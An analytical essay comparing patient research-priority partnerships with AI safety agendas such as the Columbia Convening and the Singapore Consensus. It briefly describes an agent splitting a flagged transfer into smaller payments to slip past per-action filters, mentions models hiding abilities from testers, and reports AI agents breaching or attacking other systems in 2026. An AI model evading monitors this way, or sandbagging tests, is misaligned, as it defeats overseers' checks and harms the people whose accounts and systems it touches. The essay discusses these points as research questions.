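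Combining the rankings can also remove a question that one group cares about a great deal. If only two of the five invented questions went to the workshop, diet would be left out, although it was the patients' clear favourite. The alliance reports that this has happened in real partnerships. In the type 2 diabetes partnership, patients and clinicians disagreed so much that the steering group abandoned the combined ranking and took the top ten from each group, which gave 23 questions. It then added one more that Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents had ranked in their top ten. The adult social work partnership took a top ten from each of its three groups, which gave 21 questions after overlaps. Taking a top ten from each group seems the better rule for a shortlist, since participants can only discuss a disagreement at the workshop if the questions they disagree about are on the shortlist.

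### What patients and clinicians want studied

The alliance exists partly because of a study of knee osteoarthritis published in 2000. Tallon and colleagues found that the vast majority of published studies of treatments for the condition were drug trials, but patients and clinicians had little enthusiasm for these and wanted better research on physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping.

Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, looked for the same mismatch across many conditions. They found 126 mentions of treatments in the 149 priorities from the first 14 partnerships, which finished between 2007 and 2013. They compared these with the treatments tested in random samples of 879 non-commercial and 803 commercial trials that recruited patients in the UK and were on an international register between 2003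 and 2012. The table includes the corrections from their December 2015 erratum.

| Type of treatment | Partnerships' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs, vaccines and biological treatments | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Everything else, such as exercise, psychological therapy, education and social care | 59% | 32% | 3% |

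Companies mostly test drugs, unsurprisingly, since they sell them. But even in non-commercial trials, drugs made up twice as large a share as they did in the partnerships' priorities.

The second gap, between 18% and 37%, may be smaller than it looks. The "everything else" row includes priorities that named no particular treatment, such as how to reduce weight gain in people with schizophrenia, and the answer could turn out to be a drug. The register also consists mostly of clinical trials, so it would miss other kinds of study that may suit non-drug treatments better, as Crowe and colleagues acknowledge. One of them, Katherine Cowan, co-wrote the alliance's original guidebook, so they were not disinterested. None of this could plausibly explain the difference between 18% and 86%.

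Crowe and colleagues suggest that some questions never occur to researchers. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a national collaborative of respiratory researchers, said that without the asthma partnership nobody would have identified breathing exercises as a subject with so much support. A randomised trial of breathing exercises followed. Drug trials are also easier to design than trials of a psychological therapy or a new way of organising a service.

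The way non-commercial funders award money can also narrow a research agenda. An earlier study by Chalmers and colleagues, which Crowe and colleagues summarise, covered British trials that these funders supported between 1980 and 2002. The Medical Research Council and charities mostly funded ideas that researchers proposed, and these trials were largely about drugs, cancer and heart disease. Health departments more often chose a question and then invited proposals, and their trials covered many more treatments and illnesses.

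*Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* found a similar mismatch for people on or close to dialysis. Only about 20% of clinical research addressed any of the top ten priorities of patients and their caregivers, and this held across leading journals, trial registers and major national funders. That figure is hard to interpret because nobody has established what share of a field's research ten questions should receive. It is more worrying that four of the ten priorities got almost no attention.

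### Whether anyone funds the questions

Patients and clinicians have a real say in ranking the top ten questions, but funders do not have to act on the list.

According to the James Lind Alliance's *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, 17% of top-ten priorities have led to funded research that is under way or complete. The figure rises to 45% when it includes outcomes such as a funded doctorate or a brief inviting researchers to apply.

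It is hard to say whether this is a poor return, because there is no comparison with similar questions that never appeared on a list, and some of the studies might have happened anyway. But a national trial for the NIHR's Health Technology Assessment programme typically costs more than £1 million. If 200 days of work redirects even one such trial towards a question that patients and clinicians care about, the partnership may well have been worthwhile.

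In *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 people who between them knew about 25 partnerships, and reported that the partnerships often led to new funding. But 13 of the 20 had led a partnership, which gave them some reason to remember its successes. Interviews like these are therefore more useful for learning how a priority gets funded than for estimating how often that happens.

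Some priorities stall because a question broad enough for everyone at a workshop to support is usually too broad for a grant. The Health Technology Assessment programme wants a question to specify the patients, the treatment, what the treatment would be compared with and the outcome to be measured. It may also turn down a question because a study is already under way, no feasible study could answer it, or other diseases seem more pressing. After publishing its list, the cystic fibrosis partnership therefore explored four of its priorities in more depth, asked people with an interest in the disease to rank eight specific trial questions, and asked patients how likely they would be to take part.

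The James Lind Alliance passes each list to the NIHR's research programmes, according to its *Setting up a Priority Setting Partnership* (2023). One of these programmes, which covers how health and social care services work, has a standing call for research linked to the partnerships, advertised in Health and Care Research Wales' *2025/331 NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships rolling funding opportunity*.

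A list that researchers made for themselves fared much better. In 2015 a network of researchers in children's emergency medicine in the UK and Ireland published a set of priorities based on a survey of its members. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that the network's studies have since addressed most of them, but also that no patients or families took part and that the professionals may have favoured their own research plans. The two results are not strictly comparable, but this list probably did better because the people who ranked the questions also ran the studies, which patients are seldom able to do.

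### How AIDS activists changed drug trials

AIDS activists in the United States got much closer to running the studies, as the sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996). In the late 1980s there were few treatments, and joining a clinical trial was often the only way to get a promising drug. ACT UP, a protest group formed in New York in 1987, demonstrated against the federal agencies that approved drugs and paid for trials. Some of its members, most of whom had no scientific training, also taught themselves virology, immunology and statistics. They read trial protocols, went to conferences and learned to argue with researchers in scientific terms.

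The activists' best arguments were about both ethics and method. Many trials gave some patients a placebo or barred participants from taking other medicines, including ones that could prevent deadly infections. Activists said this was cruel and also produced bad data, because desperate patients shared their pills or secretly took other drugs. They added that a trial limited to unusually "clean" patients would reveal little about the people doctors actually treat. Some biostatisticians already held similar views, so the activists had allies inside the profession.

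AIDS activists won looser entry rules for trials, more freedom for participants to take other medicines, and a scheme that gave some patients experimental drugs outside the trials. They also pressed researchers to recruit more women and people from ethnic minorities. By the early 1990s, activists sat on the committees of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the federal network that designed and ran many of the trials. They had leverage that a patient with a top ten list of research questions lacks, because researchers could not fill or complete a trial if patients distrusted it.

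But learning the science divided the movement. The activists who became experts were mostly educated white gay men, and they spent more and more time with researchers and officials. Other members, including many women and people of colour, complained that the experts no longer spoke for them. In 1992 several of the experts left ACT UP in New York and formed a separate organisation, the Treatment Action Group. Epstein argues that expertise won the activists a hearing but also created a new hierarchy among them. CONSIDER later found a milder version of this problem in EU projects, where professional staff tended to lose touch with the people they represented.

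A priority-setting partnership largely avoids the problem because it requires less of patients. They need to know what living with the illness is like, and a single day at a workshop does not turn them into insiders. But this limited role gives them no guaranteed say in how researchers later design the study.

### Where the method depends on medicine

A partnership has to know whose votes to count. It can usually define the group by a diagnosis, and a charity can often reach the people who have it. Even within medicine, the method is harder to use when the group is harder to define. The oral and dental health partnership struggled to get responses to its first survey, perhaps because there was no single patient group and people with ordinary teeth did not think of themselves as patients. Elbow surgery and foot and ankle surgery had no specific support groups through which to reach people.

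This approach also needs a funder that has no product to sell and is willing to commission research on other people's questions. The NIHR can pay a university to test breathing exercises even though nobody will make much money from them. Such funding also lets partnerships exclude drug companies, because many of the questions they choose can be studied without a company's help. But only one company has the means to study some questions about an unreleased AI model, and it could still refuse to study them if it were excluded from the ranking.

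Finally, ranking medical questions requires very little secret information. Patients know their own symptoms, clinicians know which decisions leave them unsure, and the evidence check relies mainly on reviews that anyone can look up. The alliance publishes the questions, the evidence check and the ranking, and partnerships can invite funders to watch the workshop. But if a drug company has answered a question in a trial it never released, reviewers may not know about it, and the partnership could give that question one of its ten places.

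## A safety research agenda written outside the laboratories: the Columbia Convening

People who work on AI safety disagree about what "safety" covers, and whoever defines it also decides which questions can go on the list. Patients and clinicians who rank questions about asthma do not face this problem because they agree on what asthma is.

### The dispute over the word "safety"

The disagreement became very public in the autumn of 2023, when the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 organisations, including the Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, signed an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, they objected that the summit left out the workers and communities most affected by AI and dwelt on remote, existential risks. They wrote that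 for many people, harm from AI meant losing a job to an algorithm or being unfairly profiled for a loan.

Sunak defended the focus in a speech on 26 October. He said nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk yet, but the consequences would be incredibly serious if it materialised. He also argued that governments should do the research first, because they could not write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. He had put £100 million into a taskforce to do it.

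Civil society participants at the summit rejected that order. On 1 November seven organisations and five individual experts signed the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They argued that a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy and security lapses already justified regulation. They wanted researchers to study AI where people use it, and to ask whether AI was the right tool at all. They also wanted any research that informs policy to be independent of industry, with regulators and researchers setting the terms of access to data.

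The institute introduced the statement as a call to put established harms first "instead of narrowly focusing on ‘frontier’ models". The statement itself is milder. It asks governments to address the full range of risks, and one signatory, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, works on extreme ones. The statement's main argument is that institutions built for current harms will also be needed for future ones. That seems right for independent testing and legal liability, which a regulator needs whatever the harm. It is less convincing for questions such as whether a model can hide its abilities from testers, because enforcing discrimination law will not produce a way to find out.

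One signatory, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, had made a related case about research that July with the philosopher Seth Lazar. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they observed that companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI, both current and potential. This claim is stronger than the one in the joint statement, because if they are right, even someone who cares only about extreme risks should want a different research agenda.

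People who prioritised extreme risks replied that a broader definition would make the term useless. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of human extinction from AI for more than a decade. Yudkowsky wanted separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' loan decisions fair, since these are different problems. He also suspected that some bias researchers were broadening the term to stop work on extinction. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, asked people to name the concern they had in mind. Albergotti feared that work on bioweapons would suffer if the public associated it with quarrels over diversity in AI-generated pictures. Nelson answered that AI safety had always covered a mixture of issues and that the British government had changed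 the meaning by narrowing it.

Yudkowsky's point is a good reason to have separate teams, but it offers little help in deciding how much money each should get, and the name matters mainly because it affects funding. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for including bias, misinformation and privacy, and for judging all efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits. Someone would still have to decide what counts as merit when comparing a project that might prevent a small chance of catastrophe with one that would certainly keep some people from being wrongly refused benefits.

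Critics often add that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds weak links in that argument. For example, the success of ChatGPT probably explains both the rush of investment in AI and the growing worry about extinction, so the worry need not have caused the investment. In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. However, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this result leaves open what happens to funding and institutional agendas. Research money spent on one concern is not available for the other, even if people can worry about both.

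### Who wrote the agenda

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics tried to write a different agenda instead of only criticising the existing one. On 19 November 2024, they held the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety in San Francisco, one day before the government AI safety institutes met there. More than 45 people came to discuss a 40-page background paper that twelve experts had spent six weeks preparing. The proceedings appeared in June 2025 as *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025).

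Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* lists 51 names, including the facilitator's. It marks 16 of them as members of the working group, which had twelve members, perhaps because it counts the organisers. The nonprofits included EleutherAI, which builds open models, the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Partnership on AI. Officials came from France, Taiwan and the US AI Safety Institute. The French government co-sponsored the event as part of its preparations for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025.

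The working group also had members from Google DeepMind, Meta and the French developer Mistral, so the agenda came from outside the laboratories only in the sense that no laboratory ran the process. No listed member came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

No trade union, patient group or other representative organisation took part either. François and colleagues twice cite a survey by National Nurses United, an American union, on how AI in hospitals endangers patients, but no nurse helped to decide what to study next. A Stanford Ethics in Society account of a workshop that Lazar co-organised calls community advocacy groups a notable omission from much AI safety work and their precise role an open question.

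François and colleagues report as a finding that openness can make AI safer, but the hosts, Mozilla and Columbia, held that view before the work began. In October 2023 they had coordinated an open letter, with more than 1,800 signatories, which called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety. Many of the participants build or sell open models, so they were not neutral either. None of the agenda's five tracks covers when a model would be too dangerous to release openly, a question that a group with more sceptics would surely have raised.

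### What the agenda asks

Most of the agenda concerns open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, and the developers who build products on them. It does not rank its five tracks, and François and colleagues do not describe a vote.

One track concerns the stages of AI development at which public participation would improve safety. Communities could help label training data, attack a model to find its faults, report incidents or write the guidelines raters use to judge its answers. François and colleagues prefer methods that give communities tools to use directly over those in which a developer interprets what the community wants. They also ask how to keep participation from becoming free labour. Paying participants is not an obvious solution, since research on blood donation suggests that money can put off people who give for moral reasons.

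Another track concerns content classifiers, which are separate models that check what goes into or comes out of a chatbot and block what breaks the rules. The working group compared 20 filters and related tools. Thirteen worked only in English, and one could handle images. Classifiers also make biased mistakes. For instance, early versions of Google's Perspective API rated comments as more toxic if they contained words such as "Muslim" or "gay". Developers wanted filters that cover more languages and media, have adjustable rules, and explain why they blocked something.

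The track on safety tools covered what is missing for people who build on open models. In child protection, the working group found no open benchmark for testing a model. Existing filters mostly recognise images already in a database, so they miss newly generated ones. The law, for good reason, restricts who may hold the material researchers would need to build better tools.

The agenda's questions about agents, systems that take actions for a user, remain relevant. François and colleagues describe a banking agent that may view balances, save payment templates and set up automatic payments. Each permission looks harmless, but together they would let the agent replace one $30,000 transfer, which the bank would flag, with three of $9,999 in the middle of the night. A filter that examines one action at a time would miss this, so the agenda calls for safeguards that follow the whole sequence.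 It also calls for a catalogue of agents' actions and their risks, better ways for users to say what they want, and research on who should be liable.

The last track covers harms that the usual lists leave out. Companies tend to consider the person typing into a system and forget the people whose lives its output affects. François and colleagues compare this with car safety, where a heavier car may protect its driver but endanger pedestrians. Their examples include benefits decisions, policing, the environmental effects of data centres, and war. They name Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies willing to supply AI for US national security, and argue that nobody has shown that foundation models are fit for choosing military targets.

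The working group started from existing lists of harms, although François and colleagues acknowledge that these lists probably overrepresent developers' views. The group also set aside AI's effects on jobs and education as important subjects for later. The union in the earlier example, which wanted research on workplace surveillance, would have found little about it in this agenda either.

François and colleagues give four reasons for participation. Two are familiar, namely local knowledge and democratic legitimacy. The third is that outside input strengthens public laboratories and independent researchers, which keeps knowledge from being concentrated in a few companies. The fourth is that outsiders can offset conflicts of interest. In an example from the agents' track, a thorough attack on an agent may reveal a fault that only a redesign can fix, which gives a developer reason to prefer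 simpler tests whose findings are easy to patch. The conflict-of-interest argument supports involving anyone who is independent and competent, whether or not they represent the people affected.

### How it compares with Google DeepMind's agenda

Google DeepMind, which had an employee in the working group, published its own agenda in April 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, deals with harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. It divides the risks into misuse by people, misalignment (a model knowingly acts against its developer's intentions), mistakes, and structural risks, which arise when many people and systems interact and no single one is at fault. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

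| Subject | Columbia Convening | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public participation | A track of its own | No comparable line of work |
| Filters and monitoring | Adjustable filters for many languages, media and uses | Monitoring to keep dangerous help from people who would misuse it |
| Access to models | Free tools for people who build on open models | Security and restrictions on access |
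| Agents | Misunderstood requests, hijacked agents, harmless steps that add up to harm | Chiefly models that pursue aims their developers did not intend |
| Neglected harms | War, policing, benefits decisions, the environment | Mostly outside its scope |
| Supervising models more capable than their supervisors | Absent | Central |
| Interpretability | Mentioned as a benefit of openness | A supporting line of research |
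| Highly skilled attackers | Left for separate discussion | Central |

The two agendas share little beyond an interest in monitoring, particularly of agents. Much of what worried the Convening falls under mistakes, such as a hospital transcription tool that invents remarks. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most mistakes. That may be true where a company tests its product properly, but the Convening complained that hospitals and border agencies use these systems before anyone has done so.

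The agendas favour opposite approaches to access, and each gives the least coverage to the problems its favoured approach handles worst. Once a company has released a model's weights, it cannot monitor who uses them or withdraw them from a user who turns out to be dangerous. Google DeepMind's plan for misuse therefore does not transfer to open models. The Convening excluded skilled attackers from its agenda, although this loss of control matters most with them.

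### What organisations ranked first around the Paris summit

The French government also consulted the public before its summit. More than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts took part from September to December 2024, and they strongly demanded regulation, according to *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*. The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* adds that participants wanted international scientific cooperation on AI risks and a public report card on companies' promises.

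A follow-up survey is more informative because respondents had to choose between priorities. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) describes how 61 people at a side event on 11 February 2025 proposed measures, which the organisers reduced to ten. Over the next two weeks, 44 organisations ranked them. A first place earned ten points, a second place nine, and so on, and each measure's score is the average of the points it received.

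| Measure | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Binding "red lines" that prohibit certain systems | 7.25 |
| Compulsory independent audits | 6.52 |
| Crisis management and rapid response | 5.98 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5.27 |
| A strong role for civil society | 4.73 |
| Support for the network of AI safety institutes | 4.36 |
| Regular independent scientific reports | 4.21 |
| "AI for good" projects | 3.77 |
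| Sustainability, equity and labour protections | 3.57 |
| Regular high-level summits | 3.16 |

Regulation clearly came ahead of research. The two measures closest to research, the institutes and the scientific reports, came sixth and seventh. A high average score does not establish consensus, although Jeanmaire and colleagues read it that way. A measure scores 7 if everyone ranks it fourth, but also if two thirds rank it first and a third rank it last. The scores add up to about 49, rather than the 55 that complete rankings would give, so some organisations presumably left measures unranked.

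The respondents were mostly research institutes, think tanks and advocacy groups. Labour protections ranked ninth, and might have ranked higher if more unions had responded. More importantly, all ten options were governance measures, so the survey cannot show whether these organisations would rather fund work on bias or on deception by models. Their second choice still implies some demand for research, because auditors need reliable tests and many of the harms in question have none yet.

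### What came of the agenda

François and colleagues attach no budget, funder or deadline to their five tracks. The clearest result is Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a nonprofit that builds free safety software and began work at the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. François's *Launching ROOST* puts its initial funding at $28 million. Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) reports that Alphabet, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord were behind the initiative and that it focused on child safety.

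In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* says the company had worked on it with ROOST for months. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* says that users can write their own content policy for the classifier and that it gives reasons for its decisions. Developers had asked for both features, among others, at the Convening, which OpenAI did not attend.

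The Convening may not deserve much credit for this. ROOST opened less than three months after the meeting, and raising $28 million from a coalition of companies usually takes longer, so its founders had probably started before. In 2023, Google researchers had also described classifiers that developers could adapt to their own policies. The Convening more plausibly helped by bringing together people who could act on what they agreed. Camille François led the proceedings and the public launch of ROOST. Similarly, the children's emergency doctors whose priorities fared so well also ran the studies.

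Working outside a laboratory let the group criticise military contracts by name and publish everything without any company's approval. They also avoided much of the confidentiality problem by choosing open models, which anyone can download and test. But this approach does not give access to the closed systems that many people use. François and colleagues note that GPT-4's interface did not provide the probability scores needed for some standard measures of how well a filter works. Outsiders with a downloaded model also cannot see what millions of users ask a company's chatbot, or how often it harms them.

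Renaissance Numérique's *AI Governance* (2025) describes a similar limit in public decisions. Civil society organisations have the most influence when an issue is first raised and when the results are reviewed, and the least when an institution makes the decision. In research, the equivalent decision is what to fund. The companies that paid for ROOST needed better filters and child protection themselves. They had much less reason to pay for work on the Convening's questions about military targeting or benefits decisions, and the organisations that raised those questions could not fund it on their own.

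## Civil society participants in the Singapore Consensus

Most people at the Columbia Convening already favoured open models. Singapore's government looked for agreement among people with less in common, including researchers from the United States and China. On 26 April 2025 it brought more than 100 participants from 11 countries to a meeting on technical AI safety research. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) set out the resulting priorities. A second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, had participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an update, was published that July.

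### How the writers reached a consensus

Participants at both meetings responded to an existing text. For the first edition, a planning committee of eight academics wrote a draft that drew on the first *International AI Safety Report* and on published research agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Everyone at the conference received the draft and could comment in writing or in person. After several rounds of changes, the writers kept what they considered "points of broad consensus". The 2026 edition started from the 2025 text and followed the same procedure, with a steering committee of 14.

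The Singapore Consensus does not specify how many people had to agree for a point to count as broad consensus, or whether one firm objection could remove it. Neither edition reports a vote or includes the comments, so outsiders can't tell which suggestions the writers rejected. A James Lind Alliance partnership, by contrast, has to publish the longer list from which it chose its top ten priorities.

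Contributors to both editions took part as individuals, so an employee's comments do not commit their laboratory to anything. *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends the 2025 text to governments and developers as a research roadmap. But the text provides no funding, and government institutes decide separately what their grant programmes will support.

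### Who took part in 2026

The 2026 edition names 120 people. The count below includes each person once, under the first affiliation given. Laboratories are companies with their own large general-purpose models, a broad definition of the frontier that includes Ant Group, G42 and Huawei. Public research institutes, such as Inria in France and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, are counted with the universities. The contributor list does not include the type of each organisation, so some classifications required judgement.

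| Affiliation | Steering committee | Writing coordinators | Secretariat only | Other contributors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratories | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Other companies and industry bodies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| Governments and intergovernmental bodies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 14 | 20 |
| Universities and public research institutes | 10 | 2 | 0 | 23 | 35 |
| Technical safety nonprofits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
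| Policy, advocacy and dialogue organisations | 2 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 26 |
| Representative organisations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unclear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 7 | 5 | 94 | 120 |

Civil society organisations account for 39 of the 120 people listed, about a third, compared with 23 from companies. The exact figure depends on a few borderline cases, such as the four people from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that could also count as a business. Of the 13 people from technical safety nonprofits, five belong to MATS Research or the Singapore AI Safety Hub, which mainly train or host researchers. METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which test or study frontier models, had people on the 2025 list but have none on this one.

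The number of representative organisations would still be zero under any plausible classification. The Partnership on AI has members, but they are companies, universities and nonprofits. Humane Intelligence, which runs public tests of AI models, and Digital Futures Lab, which studies technology's effects on society in India, are probably closest to the people affected by these systems, but neither represents a membership.

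### Who held the pen

Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute supplied 11 of the 39 civil society participants, including all seven who had a formal role. Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI was one of the three lead writers, alongside Stephen Casper of Harvard and Sören Mindermann of Cambridge. The other four writing coordinators came from Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singaporean agency that supplied most of the secretariat. Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute also each had a seat on the steering committee.

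No laboratory had an employee in any of these roles. The closest the companies came was a steering committee seat for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading laboratories set up. The Future of Life Institute therefore formally had more control over the wording than Anthropic or OpenAI did. This is unusual, and a stronger position than the focused roles that CONSIDER found in some EU projects.

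The change since 2025 is smaller than it looks from the listed affiliations. In the first edition, nobody on the planning committee or among the writing coordinators was listed under a civil society organisation. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, was in both groups but was listed under his university, MIT. The second edition lists him under the Future of Life Institute. Concordia AI's promotion is a real change, since its head, Brian Tse, was an ordinary contributor in 2025.

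The document shows only that the other 32 civil society participants commented, which could mean anything from rewriting a section to attending for two days. The hosts did not always mention them. In its announcement, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI) describes the first meeting as a gathering of people from "academia, industry and government".

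### What the 2026 edition asks researchers to study

The 2026 edition groups research into four areas. Risk assessment covers measuring what a model can do and how likely it is to cause harm. Development covers ways to build safer models, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. The document cites an experiment in which filtering out text on biological hazards was over ten times more effective than other methods at making a model resistant to learning that material later. Control covers monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves. Societal resilience covers how the rest of society can prepare for and recover from failures and misuse.

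For policymakers, Casper and Mindermann also sort the work into seven subjects: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. Needs common to all seven include agreed risk thresholds, secure facilities for outside testers, and shared incident reporting.

The section on mental health would interest the helpline charity in the earlier example. It proposes trials of how chatbots affect users' mental health, with a gradual rollout like that of a new medicine, and monitoring to find users who may be vulnerable. The document also cites a study of a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, where posts about attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before journalists reported the problem. So specialists can put a subject on the list without hearing from the people affected.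 They may still need the charity's help to design the study, because somebody has to decide which messages suggest that a teenager is in danger and what the system should do next.

The union that wanted research on workplace surveillance would find less of what it asked for. Labour and privacy are listed among the many things that field tests might examine, but none of the seven subjects is about working conditions. The one on agents in the economy is mainly about making agents reliable enough for businesses to adopt.

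The Singapore Consensus lists research priorities but does little to rank them. It reports a "high level of agreement" among contributors, but acknowledges that they do not all agree on how to prioritise the research. They seem to have agreed that each topic was worth studying, which is much easier than agreeing on which topics should not be funded.

### Why societal resilience became a fourth pillar

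The 2025 edition covered societal resilience in a short subsection at the end of its chapter on control. The 2026 edition gives it a full chapter of about six pages. Some of this is rearrangement, since the new chapter opens with methods for tracking AI models, hardware and AI-generated content, most of which were also in the control chapter in 2025. But it gives much more space to preparing for incidents and to the rules and institutions that AI agents will need.

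Casper and Mindermann attribute the change to the growing number of incidents, which they take to show that prevention alone is not enough. They point to cyberattacks, sexual images made without consent, and open-weight models whose safeguards users can remove. Their argument is reasonable, because if anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards, hospitals and banks need to withstand the attacks that follow.

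Nothing in either edition shows that civil society participants caused the change. They could have, since three of the seven writing coordinators came from civil society organisations, but the change has other likely sources. The second *International AI Safety Report* had appeared in February 2026 with a chapter on societal resilience, and the new chapter refers readers to it. Casper, Yoshua Bengio and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI worked on both documents. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange*, the official page for the event, also cites that report to explain how AI had changed since the first meeting.

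Before the 2026 meeting, Josephine Teo, digital minister of the host country, Singapore, predicted in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* that systems of several interacting agents would come up. Both the main text and a companion report on managing the risks of agents covered them. Separating the hosts' influence from that of others would require the drafts and the comments on them.

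Resilience should be the easiest area in which to involve representative organisations. Nurses know how a hospital copes when its computers fail, and teachers see how pupils respond to fake images of a classmate. The 2026 edition calls resilience work interdisciplinary and assigns it to companies, governments and "other stakeholders", but the new chapter's agenda came from much the same kind of people as before.

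### Whether rivals share an interest in safety research

The Singapore Consensus argues that competing companies and countries have reason to cooperate on some safety research. It calls this research an "area of mutual interest", meaning work that rivals can share without losing much. For instance, knowing how to filter bomb-making instructions out of training data does not help a company win many customers. An accident at one company can also turn the public and regulators against all of them, so each gains if the others are careful. Tegmark and colleagues compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information and standards.

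Casper and Mindermann confine the argument to research outside "areas of sensitive intellectual property". The 2025 edition adds that rivals may want to warn one another about a dangerous ability, but that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be too sensitive to share. Laboratories decide for themselves what counts as sensitive, so a company could accept the principle and still share very little.

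Shared incident reporting is a good test, because the 2026 edition lists it as an area of mutual interest and compares it to aircraft manufacturers pooling accident data. Suppose there are ten companies, and each incident report saves each of the other nine $1 million by letting them fix the same fault. Reporting costs the company that does it $3 million in lost customers and legal claims. If every company reports one incident, each gains $9 million from the others' reports and loses $3 million, for a net gain of $6 million. But a company that stays silent while the others report gains the full $9 million. Each company therefore does best by not reporting, and if none of them report, none of them gain anything.

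The figures are invented, but they show that companies can all benefit from a reporting scheme without benefiting from making their own reports. Aviation deals with this partly by compulsion, since governments investigate serious accidents whether or not the manufacturer wants them to.

Events in 2026 fit this picture fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed some incidents, but they chose what to say and when. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that Anthropic revealed in July that its model Claude had breached three companies' systems during tests. In September, OpenAI confirmed that software built on its models had targeted another website before its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It is unclear when OpenAI learned of the earlier case, but other companies heard about it at least two months late.

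Governments were still asking for a common system months after the second edition. In September, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and 21 other leaders signed a statement calling for shared reporting of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, were not part of it, although they had pledged further talks with each other on AI safety. A few days later, a Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, listed incident reporting among the things countries should agree on, according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Wong proposed an international pilot scheme on 28 October.

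The Consensus was probably right that many parties want incident reporting, but too optimistic if it expected their shared interest to be enough. It partly concedes this when it says that market incentives failed to prevent some recent incidents that researchers had known how to avoid, and it asks policymakers to set up reporting requirements for developers.

Civil society organisations have another reason to be wary of the argument, which is that it supports research that suits every rival, and such research may not suit the public. Rivals can also share an interest in leaving a question unstudied. For example, all the laboratories might prefer that nobody measure how often their chatbots keep lonely users talking for too long, because the answer could lead to lawsuits against each of them.

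### Which questions drop out

Both editions exclude AI policy research from the start, so participants were never asked about some contested questions. The most obvious in 2026 was whether companies should slow or stop AI development. The contributors included staff of ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, which have campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, as well as employees of companies that hope to build it. Singapore's government considers the question closed. In September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said it was "too late to call for a halt", according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*.

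The 2026 edition still addresses the subject in technical form. It calls for better measures of how far AI is automating AI research, and for hardware that could prove whether a company or country is keeping its commitments. Both a treaty to halt development and much weaker agreements would need this kind of verification, so people who disagree about a halt can still support the research. This is perhaps the best argument for writing an agenda by consensus.

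Casper and Mindermann treat open-weight models similarly, asking developers to test, before releasing a model, what someone could do with it after retraining it for harm. They also say that some models may be too dangerous to release openly, while keeping others closed could hold back science or concentrate power. They do not explain how to tell these cases apart, and the Columbia Convening also left this question out.

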